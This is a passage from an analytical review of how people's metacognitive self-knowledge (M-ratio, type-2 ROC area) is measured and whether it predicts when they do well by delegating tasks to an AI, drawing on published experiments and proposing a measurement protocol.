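The M-ratio divides out how well people do the task, which makes comparisons between them fairer, but a team's score still depends on task performance. Someone with a higher M-ratio can therefore gain more from delegation and still end up with a lower score. With a 77% accurate AI, the less accurate colleague, whose M-ratio is 1, has a best team score of about 79%, up from 69% alone. The radiologist, whose M-ratio is 0.5, gets 84% without any help. Handing over the scans they feel unsure about doesn't change that, since they read those correctly 77% of the time, the same as the AI.

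Researchers also try to remove differences in difficulty between items, which delegators need. These differences inflate metacognition scores, as in the example of the sharp and blurry photographs. Rahnev and Fleming measured the effect in data from 31 people by comparing each person's trials at their most common contrast level with all 500 of their trials, at varied contrasts. Across all 500 trials, the area was 0.034 higher and the M-ratio 0.178 higher, although d′ was about the same.

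Variation in difficulty really does help a delegator. Rahnev and Fleming describe an extreme mixture in which half the trials show a stimulus too faint to see, so people are right 50% of the time, and the other half show it plainly, so they are always right, for 75% overall. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of trials of either kind. A person who keeps the visible trials and hands over the faint ones gets 100% of the visible trials right, and the AI gets 75% of the faint ones right, for 87.5% overall. If every trial were equally hard and the person still got 75% right, even an ideal self-monitor could reach only 81%. Every right answer the person keeps counts toward the team's accuracy, however they knew to keep it. So a test meant to predict delegation should mix easy and hard items in the same proportions as the job does, even though good laboratory practice is to keep difficulty constant.

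But the team reaches 87.5% only if the faint trials are no harder for the AI than the visible ones. If the AI's accuracy on each kind of trial matches the person's, it is right on all the visible trials and half of the faint ones. Its average is still 75%, but the team's score falls to 75% too, whichever trials the person hands over.

### When the AI struggles with the same items

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that the AI is equally accurate on every item. Suppose the person with four certainty levels keeps their 46 surest answers as before, but the 77% AI is right on only 60% of the 54 items it receives. The team then scores 40 + 32.4, or 72.4%, instead of 81.6%. This is below the 77% the AI would score alone.

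Two identities show why, and they hold whatever the pattern of difficulty:

T − a = share kept × (person's accuracy on kept items − AI's accuracy on kept items)

T − p = share handed over × (AI's accuracy on those items − person's accuracy on those items)

If the AI is right on 77 items overall and on 32.4 of the 54 it receives, it would have been right on 44.6 of the 46 that the person kept, or 97%. The person was right on only 87% of those. Their surest answers were also the AI's surest, so keeping them made the team 4.6 points less accurate than the AI alone. Delegating the other items still helped, because the AI got 60% of them right and the person would have got only 56%. To match the AI alone, the team would have needed the AI to be right on about 69% of the items it received.

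Confidence in one's own answers can then be a misleading guide to which items to keep. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of the items at each of the three lower ratings. The person beats the AI only at rating 3, where they are right on 67%. The best plan is to keep only the items rated 3 and hand over the rest, including the answers they are surest of, for a score of 78.8%. The rule "keep an item when the chance of being right exceeds a" still holds if a is the AI's chance of being right on that item, but applying it requires knowledge of the AI as well as of oneself.

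A milder form of overlap does less harm. Of the 33 discordant items in the opening example, the person gets 13 right and the AI 20. If the person is as confident in these right answers as in their other right answers, and likewise for wrong answers, keeping the answers they rated 4 gains 57% of the 13 and loses 20% of the 20. The team scores 80.4%, about a point less than under constant accuracy. The H/F needed to beat the AI rises from 1.43 to 20/13, or 1.54.

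People and AI models often find the same items hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 reasoning problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on problems it missed, which is below chance. Across all the models tested, the share of models that solved a problem had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who solved it. Since people averaged 78.8%, the figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 solved about 89% of the problems. If its errors had been unrelated to people's, a person who knew exactly when to step in could have added about 8 points to its score. Because people also did worse on the problems it missed, that person could have added only about 5.

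Shared difficulty may matter less with stronger models, at least on problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgements had been correct. The open model Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the puzzles where all three judgements were correct, and 18% of the 43 where all three were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. Someone who gives such a model the puzzles they can't solve will usually get the right answer.

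Task design can also separate the two kinds of difficulty. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament for teams of people and AI systems, with questions written so that their strengths would cover each other's weaknesses. The teamwork results are therefore likely to be more favourable than those from an ordinary job, where nobody selects the tasks to suit the team.

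In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and models answered 500 questions about collections of documents, and their errors overlapped little, though no one had designed them to differ. The human baseline and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were both right about 82% of the time. Their agreement on which questions they got right had a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Exactly one of the two was right on 107 questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored about 93%.

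Self-knowledge could close that gap only to the extent that people feel unsure when they are about to make a mistake. Of the 86 questions that the human baseline missed, 24 were easy for most models. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* attributes these misses to human limits such as tiredness and overlooking a negation. A reader who overlooks the word "not" has no particular reason to doubt their answer, so they would probably answer the question themselves and get it wrong, though the AI would have got it right.

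## How reliably one person's metaknowledge can be measured

The team scores calculated so far treat H, F and the area under the type-2 curve as known, but in practice these values are estimates from a limited number of answers. The person with four certainty levels has an area of 0.73, based on 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of about 0.63 to 0.83. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the ends of that range correspond to best team scores of about 78% and 84%. If the person had answered only 25 items, the range would be 0.52 to 0.94, which runs from almost no self-knowledge to nearly perfect.

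About 70% of that sampling error comes from the wrong answers, because there are fewer of them. Someone who rarely makes mistakes therefore has to answer even more items before anyone can tell how well they recognise their mistakes.

### Seventeen measures on the same data

Rahnev tested his 17 measures on six experiments from the Confidence Database, a public collection of studies with confidence ratings. In all six, people chose between two answers, such as whether a grid held more X's or O's, and rated their confidence. He dropped 58 of the 1,091 participants because their accuracy or ratings were too extreme to give stable scores.

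To check that the measures respond to self-knowledge, Rahnev altered the confidence ratings on a small share of trials, lowering them by one point if the answer was right and raising them by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In the largest dataset he used for this, the average meta-d′ was 1.14 with the original ratings, 0.98 with 2% altered and 0.72 with 6% altered. Random errors would lower the measures less, since some would happen to improve the ratings.

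He then compared each drop with the measure's normal variation between blocks of trials. With 2% of ratings damaged, the average drop was 0.35 standard deviations in blocks of 50 trials and 1.04 in blocks of 400. Sixteen measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was a little more than half as precise.

The measures differed much more in how strongly they depended on things other than self-knowledge. The table shows how much each one changed when the task became easier, and when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident. The changes are given in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

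| Measure | Easier task | Higher overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Area under the type-2 curve | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Confidence difference | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |

An effect of 2.29 is very large, so if two employees took tests of different difficulty, the gap between their areas would mostly reflect the tests. Dividing by d′ removes nearly all of the dependence on difficulty and slightly overcorrects, while subtracting d′ overcorrects much more. Rahnev also tested whether a preference for one of the two answers affects the measures and found no significant effect, but that dataset had only ten people.

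Guggenmos reached a similar conclusion about the M-ratio using 1,757 people from the same database, each with at least 400 trials. He calculated d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half, so that errors in d′ wouldn't create a false relationship between the two measures. The M-ratio fell slightly as accuracy rose, with a slope of −0.08, or −0.19 when it was estimated with Fleming's hierarchical method. A very large study could therefore find a difference in M-ratio between two groups that differ only in how good they are at the task.

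### Testing the same person twice

Comparing individuals requires a measure that gives the same person a similar score each time. Rahnev checked this by comparing scores from odd and even trials within a session (split-half reliability) and scores from different days (test-retest reliability). In both cases, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Trials behind each score | Split-half, average of 17 measures | M-ratio, between days | Confidence difference, between days |
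|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

A split-half test needs twice as many trials as the table shows, because each half produces its own score.

The M-ratio has very low reliability between days. With 100 trials a day, its reliability is 0.23. If scores follow a normal curve, this means that when two people are tested on two days, the one with the higher M-ratio on the first day also has the higher one on the second about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 400 trials a day, the figure rises to 64%.

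The confidence difference was the most stable of the 17 measures, and the area and the other raw measures were also more stable than the M-ratio. But Rahnev warns that the raw measures' stability may come partly or wholly from task performance. With 400 trials, d′ had a between-day reliability of 0.84, so someone who scores well on the raw measures twice may just be good at the task both times.

These between-day results come from 70 people doing one letter-counting task online. Rahnev notes that the results agree with an earlier study of 25 people, but the same figures may not apply to a task like reading contracts. Reliability also depends on how much people differ. If everyone in a group has similar self-knowledge, even a precise measure will rank them inconsistently.

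The high split-half figures are harder to accept. None of the 17 measures had a reliability above 0.6 at 50 trials, yet all of them were above 0.83 at 100. Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, doubling the trials should raise a reliability of 0.6 only to 0.75, so the extra trials alone shouldn't produce such a large increase.

Reliability was also lower in other data. Guggenmos found a split-half reliability of at most 0.6 for the M-ratio in studies with fewer than 400 trials per half. In those studies, a person's M-ratio in one half was, on average, no closer to their own M-ratio in the other half than to the group average. Reliability reached about 0.7 with 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Rahnev attributes these lower figures to studies that mix several experimental conditions, which is plausible. A delegation study is likely to mix conditions too, so the lower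 figures are safer for planning.

Reliability also depends on how accurate the person is. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, it was about 0.8 for people who were right 80% of the time and about 0.4 for people who were right 60% of the time.

The lowest reliability figures come from Fox, McDonogh and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*. They had 52 people judge which of two displays held more dots, once in a phone game and once in a standard laboratory version. Split-half reliability for the M-ratio was 0.04 in the game, with 40 trials per half, and 0.25 in the laboratory version, with 105 per half. People's M-ratios in the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.03).

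Average confidence, by contrast, was very stable in the same experiment. Its split-half reliability was 0.91 in the game and 0.98 in the laboratory version, and it correlated at 0.64 between the two versions. In a separate group of 120 people who played a 40-trial game twice, its between-session reliability was 0.86. A firm can therefore find out fairly quickly who tends to be confident, but it takes far longer to find out whose confidence is informative.

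### Mixed difficulty, mixed scores

Mixing easy and hard items inflates some people's scores more than others'. In the data that Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed, the computer kept adjusting the difficulty to each person's answers, so everyone saw a different mix. People who saw more varied contrasts had more inflated scores, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.50 depending on the measure. Ranking these people by score would therefore partly reflect how varied their contrasts were.

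Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty, or calculating a score at each level and averaging the scores. A delegation study needs the job's mix of difficulty, but it can give everyone the same items so that the mix doesn't vary between people. It can then report the area twice. The area across all items is what matters to the team. The area within groups of similarly difficult items shows whether people know anything about their own answers beyond what makes an item hard for everyone, but it will be less precise because each group contains fewer items.

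### Does self-knowledge carry over between tasks?

A firm could test its staff once and use the scores for every kind of work if metaknowledge is a general ability. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) looked for such an ability in 181 students. Each student answered 40 two-option questions in each of four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and working out a code from letters and numbers.

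With a hierarchical model, correlations between M-ratios on different tasks ran from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were clearly above zero. Even the strongest, between general knowledge and dots, had a wide range of 0.36 to 0.94. Mazancieux and colleagues had planned to compare areas but changed the method after collecting the data. They had a good reason, since areas would have reflected how well people did the tasks.

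When an ordinary M-ratio is calculated separately for each person from the same data, the correlations between tasks range from only 0.05 to 0.25, and the one between general knowledge and dots drops from 0.69 to 0.21. Both sets of figures can be right, because self-knowledge seems to carry over between tasks to some extent, but 40 answers measure it so imprecisely in any one person that their score on one task is almost no help in predicting their score on another.

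A smaller comparison, *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025), also found a weak relationship between tasks. It had 87 people rate their confidence on a dot-comparison task and a set of reasoning puzzles, and their gamma scores on the two correlated at only 0.13. The puzzle score came from just 12 items, so a low correlation was likely even if the ability were general.

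Average scores differ between tasks too. In *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, M-ratios averaged 1.38 for memory, 0.84 for a visual task and 0.66 for a movement task, so an M-ratio of 0.9 would be below average for memory but above average for the other two. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* also reports higher metacognitive efficiency for memory than for perception.

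Asking people how well they know their own limits cannot replace testing them. Double wrote a questionnaire with statements such as "I know when I am performing well" and gave it to 179 people who had done the dot task four weeks earlier. Those who rated themselves as better monitors were more confident on the dot task (r = 0.30), but their confidence was slightly less informative about which answers were right (r = −0.15). Among the 87 people who also rated their confidence on the puzzles, the correlation with informativeness was −0.23. These correlations are weak, and the questionnaire asked about life in general rather than dots or puzzles. But they suggest that a manager who gave delegation decisions to the people claiming the best self-knowledge would, if anything, choose slightly worse judges.

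### What 25 to 100 items can show

A delegation experiment often has between 25 and 100 items per person. That can be enough to compare groups, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out across people. Suppose people's true areas have a standard deviation of 0.07, and each person answers 50 items with accuracy and ratings like those in the four-level example. If training raises the average area by 0.05, a study with 100 trained and 100 untrained people would find a difference more than three times its standard error. If two individuals' true areas differ by 0.05, the difference is less than half its standard error, so their scores will often be in the wrong order.

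Averaging over people reduces random error but not systematic error. Fleming simulated groups of 20 people with a known M-ratio. When he estimated each person separately and ran an ordinary t-test on the estimates, the test too often found a difference from the true value if there were fewer than about 200 trials per person, because the estimates were biased in a consistent direction. His hierarchical method kept false positives under control down to about 50 trials. Neither method gives much protection against this error at 25 items, so a study of that size would do better to report areas together with accuracy.

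Assigning work by individual scores is much riskier. Suppose a firm gives 100 employees a test of 100 items and lets only the 20 with the highest M-ratios decide what to delegate. Those 20 would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on that test. At a reliability of 0.23, they would average only about 0.3 above it if tested again on a later day, because most of their apparent advantage was luck. Some of the 80 left out would judge their own answers better than some of the 20.

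Setting a cut-off for each person is also hard with only 100 items. The person with four certainty levels got 40 of their 46 surest answers right (87%), but their true rate at that rating could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 94%. The AI is right 77% of the time, which falls within that range, so we can't be sure that this person should keep those answers.

### A protocol for measuring a delegator's metaknowledge

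The steps below follow from these results and from the way delegation works.

1. Draw the items from the real job, with easy and hard ones in their usual proportions, and give everyone the same items. Fix the number before starting, because stopping when the result looks good makes chance findings more likely. For comparing conditions, Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person. For studying differences between individuals, he and Guggenmos both recommend at least 400.

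2. Show each item without the AI's answer, and ask the person how likely they are to get it right, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ask this before they choose whether to keep the item, since people who have already chosen may pick a number that justifies the choice. Guggenmos found that M-ratios were more reliable in studies where people gave their answer and their confidence in a single response, but Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, report that rating confidence while making a visual decision made people less accurate. A separate question avoids that problem.

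3. Leave the word "confident" out of the question. In Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, the word itself changed people's performance, even in a rating that had nothing to do with the task, and rewording the question removed the effect. Including a group who delegate without giving any ratings would show whether the questions are still changing what people do.

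4. Let the person choose to keep the item or delegate it, and then have them answer it either way, so that every item has a known outcome. People may not try as hard on items they have handed over, so let their own answer count on a randomly chosen tenth of those items, without saying which. They still do best by delegating whenever the AI is more likely to be right. Record the AI's answer to every item too, but don't show it until the end.

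5. Report the whole type-2 curve, together with each group's accuracy and the gap between the average stated chance and that accuracy. Mark the H and F of the actual keep-or-delegate choices on the same plot. If that point lies below the curve, people's choices made less use of what they knew than their ratings did. Also report how often the AI was right at each level of stated confidence, because the best choice depends on that as well.

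6. Compare groups inside a hierarchical model. Fleming warns against taking each person's estimate from such a model and putting it into a t-test, because the model has already used everyone's data to adjust each estimate, so the estimates are no longer independent. If the groups differ in accuracy, include accuracy in the analysis, and follow Guggenmos in calculating it from different trials than the M-ratio. For items with more than two possible answers, a multilevel regression that predicts right answers from stated confidence pools information across people in a similar way.

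7. Choose any cut-off or correction for bias on one part of the items, and measure team accuracy on the rest. The cut-off that looks best on a set of answers fits the accidents of those answers as well as the person's real self-knowledge, so its score there will usually be too high. If the study claims something lasting about individuals, test them again on another day with new items.

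## Experiments on whether self-knowledge predicts good delegation

Psychologists ran experiments much like this protocol long before people could delegate questions to an AI. Leaving a question blank took the place of delegating it, and the researchers had participants also answer the questions they left blank, so no outcomes were missing.

### Leaving a question blank

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students in Haifa the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, the students had to answer everything, guessing if necessary, and rate their chance of being right. The second time, they could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one shekel and a blank earned nothing. A wrong answer cost about half the students one shekel and the others ten.

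Leaving a question blank is like handing it to an AI with a known success rate. With the one-shekel penalty, that rate is 50%, so answering pays on average if the chance of being right is higher than that. With the ten-shekel penalty, the rate and the cut-off are both 91%.

| | Had to answer everything | Could skip, small penalty | Could skip, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer: share of given answers that were right | 47% | 76% | 88% |
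| Writing the answer: right answers given, out of all questions | 47% | 38% | 39% |
| Choosing from five options: share of given answers that were right | 64% | 84% | 91% |
| Choosing from five options: right answers given, out of all questions | 64% | 47% | 44% |

Being able to skip questions made the answers students gave much more accurate, but they also withheld some right answers. Among students who wrote their answers, the larger penalty did not seem to reduce the number of right answers any further, but the students with that penalty happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for this across both kinds of test, students with the larger penalty answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for students with the smaller one.

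These averages imply that students who wrote their answers and faced the small penalty gave about 81% of the right answers they had (H = 0.81) and about 22% of the wrong ones (F = 0.22). This is much better than the invented delegator, with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.40. So people can make good use of self-knowledge when the material suits them.

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, how well people choose which questions to answer depends on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, how closely they act on that confidence, and where they set the cut-off. Students in this experiment acted on their confidence very closely. Gamma between confidence and the decision to answer was 0.97 for written answers and 0.93 for multiple choice, and a single cut-off per student reproduced 92% of the decisions. Gamma between confidence and correctness was lower, at 0.87 and 0.68. The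 estimated cut-offs averaged 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large one, so students were stricter under the large penalty, but not as strict as it warranted.

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who knows half the answers and showed that the gain from skipping questions depends on the quality of the person's confidence. If confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, giving only the answers rated at 50% or above makes 75% of the given answers right and keeps 41 of every 50 right answers. Raising the cut-off to 90% makes 95% of the given answers right but keeps only 17 of every 50. A person who is always certain whether an answer is right or wrong, and is never mistaken, gets every given answer right and loses no right answers. If confidence is unrelated to being right, skipping loses right answers without making the given answers more accurate.

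A second experiment tried to approximate that worst case in real people. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones like the one about Australia's capital. Their confidence was about the same on both kinds, at 31% and 32%, but they got 28% of the ordinary questions right and only 12% of the deceptive ones. Gamma between confidence and correctness was 0.90 for the ordinary questions and 0.26 for the deceptive ones.

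The students nevertheless relied on their confidence almost as much for the deceptive questions (a gamma of 0.88 between confidence and answering) as for the ordinary ones (0.95), and their cut-offs were about the same. This makes sense, since people have nothing better than their confidence to go on and can't feel it becoming less reliable. A sensible delegation rule therefore won't protect someone from items that mislead them.

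Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, found that people also use confidence to decide when to look something up. Volunteers learned word pairs and could save some on a computer. They tended to save the hardest pairs, and their confidence in their memory predicted whether they later consulted the saved pairs.

### Has confidence fallen, or only the numbers?

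Higham (2007) analysed the same kind of decision with type-2 signal detection in *No Special K!*. Volunteers answered questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and lost either a quarter of a point or four points for each mistake. If a right answer earns one point, the best confidence cut-offs for answering are 20% and 80%, respectively. Higham also collected best guesses for the questions people had skipped, so he could measure how well they told their right answers from their wrong ones and how willing they were to answer.

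Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, agrees with Higham on most of the method but not on overconfidence. Koriat and Goldsmith treat overconfidence as a failure to judge one's own answers. Higham attributes it to where people place their cut-offs on the confidence scale, so two people with the same feeling of confidence might report 80% and 60%.

Higham and Goldsmith disagree about how to interpret the results of a group in Higham's study who were told after each question whether they had been right. Higham thinks feedback more likely changed only the numbers they used to express how sure they felt. Goldsmith finds it more plausible that feedback made them less sure of their answers, in which case they must also have lowered their standard for answering. The results fit both accounts, and the study didn't record all the figures needed to decide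 between them.

The difference matters to a delegator only if it changes which items they keep. Goldsmith adds that the type-2 analysis assumes that people act on their confidence, which is usually true of students but less true of some older people, some people with mental illness and people taking certain drugs.

### When people delegate and when the program does

In the photograph experiments, Fügener and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the work between online workers and the image classifier Inception v3. They collected the data between 2018 and 2021, and the classifier is now old, so the results are more informative about the workers than about AI.

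| Who decides | Accuracy | Share of photographs given to the program |
|---|---|---|
| No choice: people label everything | 71.7% | 0% |
| No choice: the program labels everything | 77.0% | 100% |
| People choose freely | 74.0% | not reported |
| People choose freely and rate their certainty | 74.8% | 13% |
| People choose, with advice to keep only photographs they are certain about | 76.7% | 34% |
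| The program automatically gets every photograph the person isn't certain about | 77.5% | 34% |
| The program decides which photographs people label | 87.0% | not reported |

The 2.3-point gain from letting people choose could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Advice and automatic delegation more than doubled the share of photographs that went to the program, but neither did significantly better than the program alone.

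Delegation worked far better when the program decided which photographs to hand to a person. The program gives each possible label a score that can be read as the chance that the label is right. Its top scores averaged 0.769 and it labelled 77 of the 100 photographs correctly, so the scores were accurate on average. Fügener and colleagues paired it with each of 146 people who had labelled all 100 photographs, and used the person's answer whenever the top score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the program alone.

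With a ceiling of 89.9%, the program could have gained at most 12.9 points from people's help, and it gained 10.0. People working alone scored 71.7%, so they could have gained up to 18.2 points from the program's help, but those who chose freely gained 2.3. A low score from this program was a very good sign that a person should label the photograph.

The method also worked on blurred photographs, which the program hadn't trained on. The program's accuracy dropped from 77% to 54%, while people working alone scored 48%. People who could delegate handed over 7.6% of the photographs and scored 51%. Using people's answers when the program's top score was below 0.50, and the program's answers otherwise, would have given about 63% accuracy, although this cut-off was the best of many that the researchers tried on the same data.

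### Did the workers lack metaknowledge?

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, the published version of the study, attribute people's poor results to "a lack of metaknowledge". Their main evidence is that workers' certainty rose with the share of unaided workers who had labelled a photograph correctly, but hardly rose among the difficult photographs. For the 59 photographs that at least 70% had labelled correctly, average certainty on the four-point scale rose from about 2.9 for a photograph that 70% got right to about 3.9 for one that everybody got right. For the other 41, it was about 2.8 for a photograph that 20% got right and 2.9 for one that 60% got right. Workers also handed over these difficult photographs more or less at random.

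This shows that workers as a group didn't recognise which of the hard photographs were hardest. It doesn't show whether each worker knew which of their own answers were right. Take two photographs with these invented figures:

| | Workers who got it right | Their average certainty | Average certainty of the others | Average certainty overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a rare dog | 20% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
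| Photograph of a cluttered desk | 60% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The overall averages are identical, so these two points would lie on a flat line. Yet on each photograph the workers who were right were one point more certain than those who were wrong. A worker with these ratings would have very useful self-knowledge.

The flat line is still some evidence against the workers' self-knowledge. If they had rated their certainty one point higher for right answers than for wrong ones on every photograph, average certainty would have risen by 0.4 between a photograph that 20% get right and one that 60% get right. It rose by only 0.1. Something about the hardest photographs must have kept certainty up, most likely that some wrong labels looked convincing, much as Sydney does.

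Other figures from the same experiment suggest that workers knew a fair amount about their own accuracy. Among the photographs they kept when choosing freely, they were right on 43% at the lowest certainty level, 52% and 68% at the next two, and 87% at the highest. However, these figures combine all workers and photographs, so some of the rise may come from good workers giving higher ratings than careless ones, and some from higher certainty about obviously easy photographs. The figures also leave out the photographs that workers handed over.

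Under the automatic rule, workers kept 66.5% of the photographs and the team scored only 77.5%. If workers were right on 87% of the photographs they kept, and the program was right on its usual 77% of the rest, the team should have scored 83.7%. Two explanations could account for the six-point gap.

One possible explanation is that the program also did poorly on the photographs workers delegated to it. If workers were in fact right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the program must have been right on only about 59% of the delegated photographs and about 86% of the kept ones. In that case workers' certainty was accurate but nearly useless for delegation, because the program could label the photographs they kept about as well as they could.

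The other explanation is that workers' top ratings were a weaker sign of a correct answer under the automatic rule. Fügener and colleagues found that workers under this rule reported more certainty than the other groups, and suspect that some claimed to be certain to stop the program from taking the photograph. If the program was right on 77% of the photographs it received, workers can have been right on only about 78% of those they kept. The program's answers to all 100 photographs are on record, so the researchers could measure how much each explanation contributes.

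Workers also lost points because they used their self-knowledge poorly, choosing a bad cut-off for delegating. Those who chose freely gave the program 13% of the photographs, although workers in the other groups were not fully certain about a third of them. At the second-highest certainty level, people were right 68% of the time, compared with the program's 77% overall, so many of them kept photographs they should probably have handed over.

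A 2021 follow-up with 289 workers shows this more clearly. About half of them saw their own answer, the program's answer and the correct one after every photograph. Overall accuracy was 53% without this feedback and 54% with it, and the typical worker in either group handed over one photograph in 100. They could have scored 77% by handing over everything, which takes no item-by-item self-knowledge. Fügener and colleagues found no general reluctance to use the AI in their earlier experiments, but it's hard to rule out here. Workers may also have been inattentive, since accuracy was much lower than in the earlier experiments, and the choices of someone who clicks through 100 photographs without looking reveal little about self-knowledge.

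A type-2 analysis within each worker could settle much of this, first for all 100 photographs and then for the 41 difficult ones. An average area under the type-2 ROC curve near 0.5 on the difficult photographs would support Fügener and colleagues' conclusion. An area well above 0.5 would mean workers knew more than their delegation choices showed. Even with 41 photographs each, an average over about 150 people would be precise enough to tell these two results apart.

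The data may already exist. Workers in the group with automatic delegation seem to have labelled every photograph, with only the answers they were certain about counting towards the score. Their ratings may be inflated for the reason above, so the best comparison would be a group who label and rate every photograph and whose ratings have no consequences.

### Explanations that lower people's confidence

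Professionals' self-knowledge can change when they learn how an AI makes its predictions. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on this, in which people chose for each case whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Half of them first saw charts, made with the popular method SHAP, of how each feature of a case moved the AI's predictions on average. Participants did not see the AI's prediction for a case before deciding, and they later made their own predictions for every case, including those they had delegated.

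In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of four flats. An estimate counted as right if it was within 10% of the true price. Without the charts, agents expected to be right 54% of the time and were right 11% of the time. With the charts, they expected to be right 44% of the time and were right 14% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate with the charts, but they were less overconfident and delegated 54% of the flats instead of 41%.

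The average error of agent and AI together fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. Handing over more flats can explain only part of this. If agents with the charts had handed over 54% of the flats, but with the same errors on kept and delegated flats as agents without the charts, the average would have been about €290,000. The rest came from smaller errors on both kept and delegated flats, which suggests that agents with the charts also chose better which flats to delegate. Chance may have helped too, because a few very expensive flats can dominate an average in euros.

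The researchers checked whether the charts had simply taught agents how to price flats. Each agent had to decide whether to delegate one flat before seeing any of its details. Among agents who kept that flat, the charts made no difference to pricing errors. The charts therefore helped only when agents could look at a flat and judge whether they were able to price it.

Even so, agents with the charts did much worse than the AI alone. The AI's average error was about €114,000 per flat, and theirs was about €70,000 higher. Delegating with perfect self-knowledge would have brought the average down to €92,000, only about €21,000 better than the AI alone. In this experiment, realising that the AI was better overall mattered far more than knowing which flats one could price.

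The first experiment couldn't measure metacognitive sensitivity, because agents rated their confidence only once, for the task as a whole. In the second experiment, in April 2025, participants rated their confidence on every case. The participants, who worked in finance or insurance, predicted whether each of 30 loans had been repaid. Half of the loans had ended in default. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers analyzed data from 152 people. They had tested the loans on a separate group beforehand to learn which ones people find hard.

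| | Right without the AI | Confidence without charts | Confidence with charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder loans (70% of the loans) | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier loans (30% of the loans) | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

Without the charts, people were only 2.3 points more confident about the easier loans, although they were 34 points more likely to get them right. They got the harder loans right slightly less than half the time but thought they had a two-in-three chance. These harder loans resemble Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions. The charts widened the confidence gap to 5.2 points.

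The study doesn't report an area under the curve, but a rough calculation shows how small these gaps are. If a person's confidence typically varied by about 15 points from loan to loan, they would have been more confident about a randomly chosen easier loan than a randomly chosen harder one about 54% of the time without the charts and 60% with them, compared with 50% by chance.

The table, like the comparison of photographs, groups cases by how hard they are for people in general, rather than comparing each person's right answers with their own wrong ones. The researchers split the loans this way so that people's own predictions wouldn't influence which group a loan fell into. Everyone predicted every loan, so a type-2 analysis within each person should be possible.

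People's confidence in themselves fell for both kinds of loan, which improves calibration for those who are overconfident overall. It fell more for the harder loans, by 6.5 points against 3.6, so people also got better at telling hard cases from easy ones. Their confidence in the AI dropped by about 2.4 points for both kinds. Their self-confidence relative to the AI therefore fell by about one point on the easier loans and four points on the harder ones, so most of the shift was on the harder loans, where it should have been.

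With the charts, delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1% and accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. Comparing these accuracies with those expected from random delegation helps show how much of the gain came from better choices. The researchers' description suggests that the AI was right on just under 70% of the loans, and the table implies that people alone were right on about 56.5%. Delegating a random 53.5% of the loans would then give an accuracy of about 63.7%, so people without the charts did no better than random. Delegating a random 59.1% would give about 64.5%, compared with the 66.0% that people achieved with the charts.

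By this estimate, about 0.8 points of the 2.8-point improvement came from handing over more loans, and about two points from choosing better ones to hand over. The estimate is rough because the gain in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than five points.

The researchers also estimated that changes in people's confidence accounted for 57% of the improvement in results and all of the increase in delegation. But they based this on the confidence ratings themselves, which reflect both the general drop and the wider gap, so the estimate doesn't show which of the two helped. The charts significantly changed delegation for the harder loans (p < 0.01) but not for the easier ones (p = 0.14). That fits with better choices, although there were more than twice as many harder loans, which makes an effect on them easier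 to detect.

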